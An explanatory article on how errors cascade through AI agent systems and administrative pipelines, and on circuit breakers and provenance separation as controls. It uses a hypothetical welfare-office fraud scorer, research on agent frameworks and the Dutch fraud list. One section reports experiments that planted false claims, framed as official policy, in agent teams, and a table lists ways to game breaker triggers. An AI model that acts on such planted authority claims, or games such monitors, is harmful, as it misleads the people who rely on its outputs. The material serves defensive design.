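# Circuit breakers and provenance separation as controls against cascading AI decision errors

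## What a cascade of AI decision errors is and what the two controls do

A cascade of AI decision errors occurs when an AI system makes a wrong decision and later decisions that use it as an input go wrong too. Other AI models, ordinary software, or people acting on the system's output may make these later decisions. Cascades are a particular concern with AI agents, programs built around a language model that carry out tasks by using software tools, reading and writing files, and exchanging messages with other agents.

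Two controls aim to limit cascades. A circuit breaker is a mechanism that automatically stops decisions from passing to the next step when a stated condition holds. Provenance separation means keeping evidence from different origins apart, in storage, access and counting, until someone deliberately combines it. ("Circuit breaker" also names a training method that interrupts harmful internal states of a language model, which is a different thing.)

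### The welfare office

In a hypothetical example, a welfare office uses a model to score 10,000 benefit claims a day for fraud. Of these, 500 are fraudulent and 9,500 are honest. The model flags 400 of the fraudulent claims and 95 of the honest ones as suspect, so 95 of its 495 flags, or 19%, are wrong.

Nobody reviews a flag before it takes effect. Each flag suspends the claimant's payment, starts debt recovery, and goes to the tax office and the housing office. With four consequences per flag, the 95 wrong flags on an ordinary day produce 380 wrong consequences.

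One day the wage data feed develops a fault that makes some honest claimants appear to earn more than they declared. The model still flags the same 400 fraudulent claims, but it now flags 570 honest ones too.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the faulty wage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged (of 500) | 400 | 400 |
| Honest claims flagged (of 9,500) | 95 | 570 |
| All flags | 495 | 970 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 19% | 59% |
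| False-flag rate | 1% | 6% |

The base rate is the share of all claims that are fraudulent, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The false-flag rate is the share of honest claims that the model flags, here 95 in 9,500, or 1%. This is different from the share of flags that are wrong, which is 19%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by nineteen to one, so even a small error rate among them produces many wrong flags.

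The base rate can do this without any fault in the system. If only 100 of the 10,000 claims were fraudulent and the model performed exactly as before, it would flag 80 of them and 99 honest claims. Of its flags, 55% would be wrong, nearly as high a share as on the day of the faulty feed.

### Two routes of spread

The first route is downstream, where a wrong output triggers further actions. In the welfare office, each step follows correctly from the one before: a wrong flag stops a payment, the claimant misses the rent, and the housing office, which already has the flag, opens a review of the tenancy.

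*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial example, also invented. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. A purchasing agent then places rush orders for materials, a planning agent rearranges the factory and books overtime, and a logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouse space in three states. Managers notice only after the company has committed millions.

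On the second route, the error returns to the welfare office. The housing office and the tax office each write "suspected benefit fraud" in their own files on the claimant. Some weeks later, a caseworker at the welfare office asks both offices what they hold and gets the welfare office's own flag back from each. The caseworker now has three files that agree, but all three derive from a single faulty wage record. That record is their evidence root, the original observation or document behind a report. Treating several reports from one root as independent support is false corroboration. Public bodies do share such flags, and the Dutch tax administration's fraud list is a well-known case.

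AI agents can do the same thing inside a single system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, describes how the bad result of one action becomes "evidence" for an agent's later reflection and learning, so that a one-off error can cause lasting drift. Some risk catalogues distinguish this from errors that simply spread downstream. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, has separate entries for errors that pass from agent to agent and compound, and for agents that repeatedly reinforce each other's outputs. Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction, using the term "conformity bias" for agreement that grows stronger as a claim circulates in a group, even if no agent had high confidence in it at the start.

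Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, directly measured how far an error spreads in six software frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They then counted, message by message, the share of agents whose output relied on the notice. An agent that mentioned the notice only to reject it did not count as relying on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, and some of those teams included agents with an explicit reviewing or quality-assurance role. The test was severe because agents are built to follow their instructions and the error was there from the start, so the result is weaker evidence of how often an ordinary slip halfway through a task would spread as far.

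Their model of the spread also shows why repetition matters. Let β be the chance that one upstream agent carrying the error passes it to the next agent in a given round. If n upstream agents carry it, the chance that the next agent takes it up is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ.

For networks in which agents communicate without a central coordinator, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37. This means an agent has a 37% chance of adopting an error if one upstream agent carries it, and a 75% chance if three do. The formula has no term for where those three agents got the claim, so three copies of one mistake raise the chance of adoption as much as three separate findings. The formula closely fitted the measured spread, as one would expect if agents treat copies like separate findings, but the experiment did not compare copies with separate sources.

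Errors do not always grow as they pass from one system to the next. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tracked hallucinations (fluent claims that are unsupported or false) along chains of agents that refined each other's answers. Over three agents, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 (a factor of 0.644), though factual consistency and response quality also fell slightly. The two findings are compatible because an average can fall while one particular claim survives every handover. A later agent is more likely to remove an invented detail than to catch a false premise it has no means to check. The faulty wage record is closer to the false premise, since the housing office cannot check the basis for the flag it receives.

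### The OWASP definition

Security practitioners now have a standard name for the problem, "Cascading Failures". It is entry ASI08 in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, published on 9 December 2025. According to *Cascading failures in agentic AI*, a guide by the security vendor Adversa AI that quotes OWASP's wording, the entry concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The faults may spread across agents, sessions or workflows, and the spread must have a measurable effect beyond the original breach.

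So an error that spreads is a cascade whether it began with a made-up fact, a planted instruction or a broken wage feed. No attacker is necessary, although OWASP uses the word "breach". Sotiropoulos (2026), the list's co-lead, defines the entry in his presentation *Agentic Security* as covering a single fault as well as a malicious event. In his example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other defence agents accept the alert as authoritative and start shutting down systems, which causes an outage.

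*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, applies the same idea by assigning the ASI08 code when a fault spreads beyond its origin across agents, sessions, workflows or a fleet. A record can have several codes, so one incident can have a code for its cause and another for its spread. Of the 451 records within OWASP's scope, 350 have several codes.

The definition of cascading failures is better established than the record of incidents. The launch post *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, gives a named incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for cascading failures. The definition also doesn't distinguish an error that triggers further actions from one that returns as apparent evidence, and that distinction matters for choosing a control.

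### Why a plausible error is hard to stop

When a program crashes, it usually returns an error code or no answer at all, so the program that called it can react. A software circuit breaker relies on these signs. It counts failed calls and, after too many, stops calling the program.

A wrong flag gives no such sign. It arrives on time and in the right format, with a valid claim number, and the payment system processes it like any other flag. Adversa AI gives the example of a price of 1000 where 100.00 was meant. Both are valid numbers, so a format check passes either one. *Dittany* (2026), a paper on repairing multi-agent systems, describes the same difficulty with text. An intermediate result may look plausible but lack support. The next agent then builds a well-formed continuation on that unverified premise, and the finished work can look orderly throughout.

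Plausibility affects how far an error spreads. In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues acted as attackers and inserted false claims in different wordings. With the framework LangChain, a bare false claim reached the final product in 0% to 3.3% of runs, depending on the type of task. When the same kind of claim was framed as official, with phrases such as "per company policy", it got through in 85% to 96.7% of runs. With another framework, CrewAI, the official framing succeeded less often, but still in roughly a third to a half of runs. These were deliberate attacks, so the percentages do not carry over to accidental errors. But they suggest a problem for the welfare office, whose wrong flags always reach the housing office in official form.

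On the day of the faulty feed, no single flag looks wrong, but the total is 970 when staff would expect about 495. That difference helps only if someone has arranged to watch the total and act on it.

### What each control does

A circuit breaker acts on the first route. It needs a trip condition, which is a measurement and the threshold that opens the breaker. Suppose, for illustration, that the welfare office's breaker opens when the day's count reaches 600 flags. The office then holds the remaining 370, so they don't take effect until someone has checked them. Unflagged claims continue to payment. The stop is limited in this way because, as *Dittany* points out, a failed run often contains sound work alongside the affected chain.

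The first 600 flags have already gone out. If the errors were spread evenly through the day, about 350 of those flags are wrong, and stopping the flow does not help the people wrongly flagged. The office has to find and undo the resulting payment suspensions, debt cases and notices, which is called recall. A breaker can also open when nothing is wrong, for example because a backlog of claims arrived at once. Such a false trip delays action on real fraud.

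The breaker does little about the second route. Wrong flags already copied into the housing and tax files stay there after the wage feed is repaired, and one returning flag does not noticeably raise the day's count. Provenance separation addresses this case. Provenance is the record of where a piece of information came from and what it passed through. If the flag carries that record, the caseworker can see that the welfare, tax and housing entries all come from one wage record, and can count them once. But a wrong flag still suspends the payment, even if the record of its origin is perfect.

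Provenance separation depends on checks being independent, meaning that, given the truth about a claim, an error in one check makes an error in another no more likely. Suppose the office adds a second check that also wrongly flags 1% of honest claims. If the two checks are independent, both will wrongly flag the same honest claim about once a day (1% of 1% of 9,500). If both read the same wage record, they may agree on all 95 wrong flags on an ordinary day, and on all 570 when the feed fails. The shared record is then a common cause, a fault or source that makes nominally separate checks fail together. Checks that partly overlap fall between these extremes and give less protection than the same number of independent checks.

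A shared model can also be a common cause of errors. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical fraud-detection system with five agents that perform different tasks but are all adapted from the same base language model. Fraudsters find a pattern of wording that the base model consistently misreads. All five agents miss it, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Keeping the agents' data separate would not have helped, because the fault was in the shared model.

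## Tracing where one decision feeds the next

A wrong flag can pass through several offices before anyone questions it, and staff in each office see only their own part of the route. A dependency graph shows the whole route. Each point is a decision or a record, and arrows lead from it to every later decision that uses it.

To map how decisions feed into one another, staff go through them one at a time. For each, they write down who receives it, what it triggers there, and whether it comes back in any form to the office that made it.

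### The welfare office's graph

The table does this for the welfare office, with one step added to the example. The caseworker who sees three files that agree records a finding of fraud, and the office sends that finding to the tax and housing offices.

| Decision or record | Who receives it | What it triggers | Does it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage record | Scoring model | A flag | No |
| Model's flag | Payment system, debt recovery, tax office, housing office, caseworker | Suspended payment, debt case, entries in two outside files | Yes, through the tax and housing files |
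| Payment suspension | Claimant and, through missed rent, the housing office | Tenancy review | Yes, in the housing file |
| Debt case | Debt collectors | Recovery of money | No |
| Tax office's entry | Caseworker, on request | Apparent support for the flag | Yes |
| Housing office's entry | Caseworker, on request | Apparent support for the flag | Yes |
| Caseworker's finding | Tax office, housing office | Both change "suspected" to "confirmed" | Yes, at the next request |

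The model's flag is a hub, a step whose output many others use. It goes directly to five places, more than any other entry in the table. The wage record has only one direct recipient, but all six other entries depend on it, directly or indirectly. Staff who counted only direct recipients would badly underestimate its influence.

One of the routes runs outside every computer system. The suspended payment causes missed rent, which shows up in the housing office's accounts. If the office checks those accounts, it finds real arrears and no sign that a wrong flag caused them. No message log will record this route, so someone has to think of it.

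The last row completes a loop in which the caseworker's finding goes out to two offices and returns at the next request marked "confirmed". The entry now carries more weight, although nobody has looked at the claimant's wages again.

Written procedures show only the arrows that someone planned, so logs are a better source where they exist. For teams of AI agents, Xie and colleagues draw an arrow from one agent to another when the first agent's output was part of the second agent's input. They count the second agent as relying on a claim if its output states the claim, or if its conclusion would fail without the claim in its input. The same test works for offices, for example by asking whether the housing office would have opened this review without the flag.

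### A model of how errors spread

Xie and colleagues use the graph to calculate whether a small error will grow. Their model follows one false claim through a team of agents, round by round, and needs three inputs.

- β is the adoption probability already described, the chance that one agent carrying the error passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ is the correction rate, the chance that an agent carrying the error drops it in one round. It covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks together.
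- A is the adjacency matrix, a grid with one row and one column per agent. The entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not.

Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i carries the error in round t. Its chance in the next round is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) · sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β · aᵢⱼ · sⱼ(t))].

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already carried the error and kept it. The rest is the chance that it was free of the error and picks it up from at least one agent it reads. The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the bracketed terms for all the other agents. If n of the agents it reads certainly carry the error, the square bracket becomes 1 − (1 − β)ⁿ, the formula for repeated exposure given earlier.

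At the start, when hardly any agent carries the error, the chance of catching it from two agents at once is negligible. The rule then simplifies to

s(t + 1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] · s(t),

where s(t) lists the chances for all agents and I is the matrix that leaves such a list unchanged. In this form the error grows by a roughly constant factor each round, 1 − δ + βρ(A). It grows if that factor is above 1, which means

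β · ρ(A) > δ.

The quantity ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph. To picture it, count all the routes of a given length that follow the arrows, allowing a route to visit the same point more than once. The spectral radius is the factor by which that count grows, in the long run, each time the route gets one step longer. (In linear algebra, it is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A.)

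In a team of six agents that all read each other, a route can continue from any agent to five others, so each extra step multiplies the number of routes by five, and the spectral radius is 5. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for teams with this layout, so the product of β and the spectral radius is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, or 74 times the correction rate δ. If one agent starts with the error, the full rule gives an average of 2.8 agents carrying it after one round, 4.8 after two and 5.7 after three. To bring the product below the threshold without changing the layout or the correction rate, β would have to fall below 0.005, or one adoption in 200 exposures.

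In a star where a hub exchanges messages with four workers, a route can go from the hub to any of the four, but from a worker it can only return to the hub. The number of routes therefore quadruples every two steps, so the spectral radius is 2. The loop in the welfare office is a smaller star, in which the caseworker exchanges records with two offices. Its spectral radius is the square root of 2, about 1.4. The rest of the table contains no other loop, so it doesn't change that figure.

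### Where the threshold fails

Suppose the welfare office stops sending the caseworker's findings to the other two offices. This removes the loop, so every route ends and the spectral radius falls to zero. A faulty wage record still reaches all six other entries, even though β times zero can never exceed δ and so, by the threshold, no error should grow.

The same thing happened when Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents, whose spectral radius is also zero. In their experiments, 92% of the agents ended up carrying the planted text. Their appendix reports this result and the chain's fitted values (β = 0.92, δ = 0.005) but does not address the zero spectral radius. It gives the margin above the threshold only for a star and for a mesh, where all agents read each other.

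The full update rule handles the chain well, so the fault lies in the spectral radius shortcut. If the error starts at the head of the chain, the rule with the fitted values predicts that 4.7 of the five agents, or 93%, carry it after four rounds. The spectral radius describes long-run behavior, which in a chain is a decay of about half a percent per round, too slow to matter within an ordinary task.

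The threshold can also be exceeded when an error barely spreads. When Xie and colleagues added a defence that screened messages between agents, the error reached only 4% of the agents in a star built with the LangGraph framework. But the fitted β was 0.04 and the fitted δ was zero, so the product was still above the correction rate. When δ is zero, a loop and any β above zero are enough to meet the condition.

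The condition also does not separate severe cases from milder ones. Two star-shaped systems without the defence were both far above the threshold, based on values fitted to logs of deliberate attacks. Yet the attacks succeeded in nearly every run with LangGraph and in only 42% of runs with CrewAI. Xie and colleagues call the indicator a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated prediction of risk.

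The fitted values also come from a narrow test. The planted text was a random, meaningless codeword, and the researchers counted an agent as affected when its output contained that exact codeword. The test measured whether agents copied text that gave them nothing to doubt. Each layout had five agents and 20 runs of five rounds. The fit adjusted two values to match four points on a curve, so a close match was likely. The fit also started every agent at the same level of error, which obscures the order in which an error moves down a chain.

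The attack logs were a harder test of the rule because the planted claims had content. Fitting the rule to the logs from the two mesh frameworks gave β values of 0.36 and 0.27, not far from the 0.37 for the codeword. But the curve typically missed the data by about 15 percentage points or more, up from about 4.

Tracing a real system therefore has to start with a list of everything downstream of each decision, whether or not there is a loop. The spectral radius is useful afterwards for comparing layouts that have loops, but a value of zero does not show that a system is safe.

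### Hubs and late corrections

In the framework experiments, which used a false notice instead of a codeword, the layout affected how fast the notice spread more than how far. The notice reached every agent in every framework except LangChain, a one-way chain, where it reached 89.2% of agents on average. In the chains, it moved forward one agent at a time. In the stars, it spread to the workers once the hub had adopted it, and in LangGraph it reached high coverage by the second message step. In the meshes, nearly all agents had it by the third step.

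Where the error started made a much larger difference to the final result. In the two star-shaped frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted the error either in the hub (a manager or supervisor agent) or in a leaf (a worker that communicates only through the hub).

| Framework | Error starts at the hub | Error starts at a leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.3 |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.3 |

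The spread model ranks these cases correctly but does not explain the size of the gap. For the layout used, a star with one hub and three workers, the model predicts early error growth only about 1.7 times as strong from the hub as from a worker. Something else must hold back the workers' errors. A worker's claim must pass through the hub before any other agent sees it, and the hub may leave it out when it combines the results. In LangGraph, the supervisor also decides which worker acts next, so a worker it never calls cannot spread anything. Part of the low figure for workers may therefore come from workers not being called or their claims being left out, rather than from good checking.

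In the welfare office, a wrong flag from the model goes to five places at once, while an error that starts in the tax office's file spreads only when a caseworker requests the file. A check on outgoing flags therefore covers far more routes than an equally careful check at the tax office. The flag check still needs a source other than the wage record, or it will repeat any error in that record.

Xie and colleagues also studied late corrections by intervening at different steps and counting the rounds of contaminated material that agents had already produced.

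| Step at which correction came | Contaminated rounds by then |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 3.9 |

They interpret this as growing resistance to correction, because later work builds on the error and agrees with it. But contaminated material will pile up whenever an error goes uncorrected, so the count shows how much there is to clean up, not how often a late correction fails. The interventions also went through different agents, an architect at steps 2 and 6 and a quality-assurance engineer at step 4. Even so, the amount of clean-up matters to the welfare office. Withdrawing a flag on the first day means restoring one payment, but withdrawing it a month later also means correcting two outside files, closing a debt case and dealing with a tenancy review.

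### Chains and feedback loops

It is less clear how much an error grows along a chain without a loop. *COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on monitoring agent workflows, argues that errors multiply from step to step. Its upper limit for the error of the final output is the product of (1 + ε) for each agent, where ε is that agent's own error. With errors of 5% at each of five steps, the limit is 1.28. But the formula gives 1 even when every agent is perfect, so the limit is very loose and isn't evidence that real errors grow.

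Measurements with real language models suggest the opposite for one kind of error. The experiment on hallucination chains by Jamshidi and colleagues covered 500 three-agent chains across ten subjects, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an improved version. The hallucination score fell by an average of 0.072 at each handover, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769 over the chain.

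These agents could compare each answer with the question and with their general knowledge, which the housing office cannot do with a flag. The result is therefore encouraging for chains that revise a text, but it provides little evidence about chains where each step acts on the previous one.

*Cascade Amplification in Administrative AI Pipelines* (2026), a preprint without peer review, examines the second kind of chain, but only in simulation. It models five AI tools that handle scheduling, documentation, coding, billing and referrals in a primary care practice. The simulation ran 1,000 synthetic patients through the pipeline 100 times. Some of its error rates, including 28% for triage, came from published studies.

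The study's main measure compares the whole pipeline's error with the sum of the tools' separate errors. A value of 1 means the two are equal, and a higher value means the pipeline's error is larger.

| Simulated pipeline | Amplification factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and coding only | 0.503 | 0.458–0.540 |
| Five tools, no feedback | 1.009 | 0.925–1.099 |
| Five tools, referrals feed back into scheduling | 2.245 | 2.032–2.486 |

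With two tools, some errors cancelled out. With five tools in a line, the total error was almost exactly the sum of the individual tools' errors. When referrals fed back into scheduling, the total was more than twice that sum. Testing each tool alone would not have revealed the difference, because both five-tool versions used the same tools and differed only in that connection.

The ranges cover only random variation within the simulation, not the larger uncertainty about whether referrals in a real practice feed back into scheduling as strongly as they do in the code. In both this finding and the spread model, a loop is a different kind of risk from a longer chain. But a factor of 1 is not reassuring in itself, because patients still experience the errors of all five tools.

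### The Dutch fraud list

The Dutch tax administration ran a system with many of the same links between decisions as the welfare office's. From November 2013 to February 2020, it used an application called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV) to record established fraud and signs of possible fraud. *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2022), the decision in which the Dutch data protection regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million, describes how the FSV was used. The minister did not dispute the facts. The regulator counted more than 540,000 signals concerning over 270,000 people, including hundreds of minors.

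Tax administration staff consulted FSV when they assessed tax returns and benefit applications, built risk models, and decided whether to fine people who owed tax or had to repay benefits. An entry in FSV could lead to closer scrutiny, which could end in a less favourable tax assessment or a refused application for rent, health-care or childcare benefit. The tax administration could also automatically refuse people with debts a personal payment plan because they were in FSV. It also passed FSV data to other public bodies and to private parties.

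According to the NL Times article *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, an anonymous report from an angry neighbour could be enough to put someone on the list. Some people were labelled fraudsters without a thorough investigation. Not all the mistakes were random, because some internal instructions used foreign nationality as a reason to select people for further tax checks.

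In terms of the spread model, FSV had a very low correction rate. When an investigation found no fraud, staff often failed to record that result in FSV, so the next reader still saw the suspicion. The people listed could not help correct their entries, because the tax administration did not tell them they were on the list, even when they asked to see their data.

FSV could also have created a feedback loop. Staff used it to record both suspicions of fraud and requests for information from other public bodies. If another body asked about someone because of an earlier FSV signal, one suspicion could have produced two entries. The regulator's decision does not document such a case or establish how many signals were wrong, and FSV was a register that people filled in, not an AI model. It is useful evidence because it shows that flags travelled between offices and affected decisions far from where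 they began.

Drawing the graph afterwards was difficult. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found in its October 2021 investigation report that access had grown to more than 5,000 employees, of whom 3,700 did not need it for their work. Staff regularly exported signals to Excel, sometimes so that colleagues without access could search them. They could export any number of signals, and no one checked the exports afterwards. The log recorded that someone had pressed the export button but not which data had been exported.

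When the tax administration restricted access in May 2019, it changed the internal link to FSV by one letter, left staff permissions in place and relied on staff not to share the new link. By the time of the fine in 2022, it had written to about 200,000 people on the list, and about half of them had learned why they were on it. The administration was still investigating which other organisations had received their data.

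## Choosing what trips the breaker

A dependency graph shows where a breaker could stop a wrong decision. The office then has to choose what trips the breaker. A threshold that is too sensitive causes false trips, and one that is too lax lets faults through. The possible signals also differ in which faults they detect, how late they arrive and how easily someone can manipulate them.

| Signal | Catches | Misses | Arrives | How someone could game it |
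|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of decisions | A jump in the number of flags | Wrong flags that replace right ones | Within the day | Keep a false campaign under the limit, or flood the office with dummy claims to force a trip |
| Rate of change | A sudden rise or fall | Slow drift | Within hours | Increase the volume gradually |
| Share reversed on audit | Wrong flags, whatever the total | Fraud that the model never flagged | Once staff have checked the sample | Choose easy cases for the sample |
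| Share reversed on appeal | Errors that people notice and contest | Errors nobody appeals | Weeks or months later | Organise mass appeals, or make appealing difficult |
| Disagreement between checks | A fault in one of the checks | A common cause | Before the flag takes effect | Show the second check the first one's answer |
| Missing or stale inputs | Gaps and dead feeds | Fresh data with wrong values | Before the model scores a claim | Put a new date on old data |
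| The model's own confidence | Unclear cases | Confident mistakes | With each output | Word a claim to raise the score, or move the threshold |

### Counting decisions

The welfare office's limit of 600 flags a day trips the breaker about 62% of the way through the faulty day. An hourly limit would trip it sooner. In an eight-hour day, about 62 flags go out in an ordinary hour and about 121 in an hour with the faulty feed. A limit of 90 an hour would trip the breaker after about 45 minutes, when 90 flags had gone out instead of 600. It would also cause more false trips, because a Monday-morning backlog can push one hour over the limit without much effect on the day's total.

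Neither limit helps if wrong flags replace right ones. Suppose another fault makes the model flag 200 fraudulent claims and 295 honest ones. The total is the usual 495, so the breaker stays closed, although 60% of the flags are wrong.

A rate-of-change rule compares each count with recent ones. It handles ordinary caseload growth better than a fixed limit does, but it misses gradual faults. If the rule trips the breaker at a 20% rise over the previous day and a fault adds 5% a day, the number of flags doubles in fifteen days without tripping it. The fixed limit of 600 would trip it on the fourth day.

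*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes breakers of this kind for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. The triggers would include a rapid rise in transactions between agents and one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources. A trip might at first only limit how often the busiest agents can call a service. Pausing all non-essential activity would be the last resort.

### Inputs, second checks and confidence

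A check on the inputs can stop a fault before the model scores any claims. The office could open the breaker when the wage file is more than a day old, or when more than 2% of its entries are blank. That would catch a feed that had stopped, but the feed in the example still delivers fresh, complete files with wrong figures in them. Comparing each claimant's wage with last month's figure would be more likely to catch that error.

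Disagreement between two checks can reveal wrong values only if the checks don't both rely on those values. Suppose a second check uses bank records, and its errors are independent of the model's. Like the model, it flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 1% of honest ones. On an ordinary day it disagrees with 174 of the model's 495 flags, or 35%. On the faulty day it disagrees with 644 of 970, or 66%. A threshold of 50% disagreement would separate the two days well.

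If the second check reads the same wage record and makes the same mistakes about honest claimants, it disagrees with only the 80 correct flags that it fails to confirm. Those are 16% of all flags on an ordinary day and 8% on the faulty day. The disagreement rate falls as the errors multiply, so staff who watched only this rate would think the system was doing unusually well.

A model's confidence can mislead in the same direction. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (2026) describes a gate for AI agents that look up documents and reason from them in stages. Each stage passes on its output only if a confidence score exceeds a calibrated threshold, and a low score triggers a local check. The gate adds about 38 milliseconds per stage, so an operator can leave it on all the time. It helps with unclear cases, but the faulty feed makes honest claimants look like textbook fraudsters, so the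 model may well be more confident than usual when it wrongly flags them.

The operator can also move the threshold. During the Israel-Gaza conflict in 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence its software needed to remove posts from the region. According to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, which independently reviews Meta's content decisions, the change reduced the risk of missing harmful posts but also led to the removal of many that broke no rule. In one case, software removed a post with footage of a strike in Gaza and then rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score and without human review. An appeal decided this way gives no new information about whether the first decision was right.

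### A daily audit

An audit measures the share of wrong flags directly. Each day, staff pick 20 of the day's flags at random and investigate them, and the breaker opens if 9 or more are wrong. If a share p of all flags is wrong, the chance of finding exactly k wrong flags in the sample is approximately

P(k) = C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k flags out of 20. Adding up P(k) from k = 9 to k = 20 gives the chance of a trip.

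On an ordinary day p is 0.19, so the sample contains 3.8 wrong flags on average, and the chance of 9 or more is about 0.8%. On the day of the faulty feed p is 0.59, the average is 11.8, and the breaker has about a 93% chance of opening. It would be about as likely to open during the fault that leaves the total at 495, since the share of wrong flags is nearly the same.

Other samples and thresholds give different results.

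| Flags checked | Wrong flags needed to trip | Ordinary days that trip | False trips a year | Faulty days caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2.8% | 10 | 81% |
| 20 | 7 | 7.2% | 26 | 99% |
| 20 | 8 | 2.6% | 9 | 97% |
| 20 | 9 | 0.8% | 3 | 93% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 85% |
| 40 | 16 | 0.2% | 0.7 | 99.5% |

With the sample fixed at 20, a lower threshold catches more faults but causes more false trips. A larger sample can catch more faults with fewer false trips, but 40 checks a day take twice as much staff time as 20.

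The best threshold depends on how often faults occur. If the feed fails on one day a year, a threshold of 9 gives nearly three false trips a year and 0.9 real ones, so about three trips in four are false. Lowering the threshold to 8 adds 6.5 false trips a year and raises the chance of catching the faulty day by 4.3 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if missing the faulty day does at least 150 times as much harm as a false trip. If the feed failed on twelve days a year, missing one would need to do only about 12 times as much harm as a false trip to justify the lower threshold.

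The calculation assumes that every ordinary day has the same share of wrong flags. Real days vary, and if the share were 25% on some harmless days, the breaker would trip on about 4% of them. The office should therefore set the threshold using several months of audit results rather than a single average.

Small faults are harder to catch. Suppose the number of wrong flags rises from 95 to 171 a day. The total is then 571, which is under the volume limit, and 30% of flags are wrong. The daily audit catches this on about 11% of days, so the fault would last about nine days on average before a trip. Staff can also combine five days of samples and trip the breaker at 29 wrong flags out of 100. This takes five days, but it catches the fault in about 62% of five-day periods, with false trips in about 1.2% of ordinary ones.

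The sample must be random, and staff must check it against something other than the wage feed. Even then, an audit of flagged claims cannot detect fraud that the model failed to flag. In the fault that leaves the total at 495, the model misses 300 fraudulent claims instead of the usual 100. A random sample of 20 unflagged claims would contain an average of 0.6 fraudulent claims, compared with 0.2 on an ordinary day, and that difference is too small to notice.

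### Appeals and the Colombian police cartoon

Appeals cost the office less than an audit because the people affected do much of the work of finding errors. But appeals are not a random sample. Suppose one in ten wrongly flagged claimants appeals, and 80% of these appeals succeed. The faulty day's 570 wrong flags then produce about 46 successful appeals, and the count misses the other 524 errors. People also can't appeal a decision they don't know about, and those on the Dutch fraud list didn't know they were on it.

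The number of successful appeals can still be a useful signal. In this example it rises from about 8 for an ordinary day's flags to 46, though the rise appears only weeks later. The success rate is much less informative, because it is 80% on both days if only wrongly flagged people appeal. A breaker for the whole flag stream should therefore measure successful appeals as a share of all flags. The success rate is more useful when all the appeals concern the same item, because they all test one decision.

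The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022) concerns such an item. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta keeps banks of images that reviewers have already judged, and its software can automatically remove posts that match them. A reviewer mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for criminal organisations, even though, according to Meta, two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank.

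In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, the software matched it and Meta took it down. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong. The software had also removed identical posts by other users. Users appealed 215 of the removals and won 210 times, or 98%.

Even that rate understated the error. After the Board took up the case, Meta reversed all the remaining removals, including those that nobody had appealed. The total number is not public because Meta barred the Board from disclosing it. Appeals can also fail for reasons unrelated to the content. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists a request that Meta stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions. Meta responded in January 2026 that it would assess whether this was feasible.

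Meta already had a system for detecting banked images with many successful appeals, and it alerted an engineering team around the time of the user's removal. The alert did not trigger a stop, and when the Board raised the case a month later, Meta had still not reviewed the image or taken it out of the bank. Xie and colleagues found a similar weakness in teams of AI agents, where detecting false claims did not reliably contain them unless the system also isolated or rolled back the affected work.

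The Oversight Board recommended that high rates of appeal and of successful appeal trigger a review of the banked image. It also asked Meta to limit the time between that trigger and the image's removal from the bank, and to publish error rates for each content policy.

Meta accepted the first recommendation in part. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which some teams were using and more were expected to adopt. It pauses enforcement on a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. Staff then review the content again. The ratio should make it harder for people to pause enforcement on a correctly banked image by filing many weak appeals. For some established banks, teams also pull out items with high appeal rates within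 48 hours for possible review.

Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture, because a later step might correct an earlier error.

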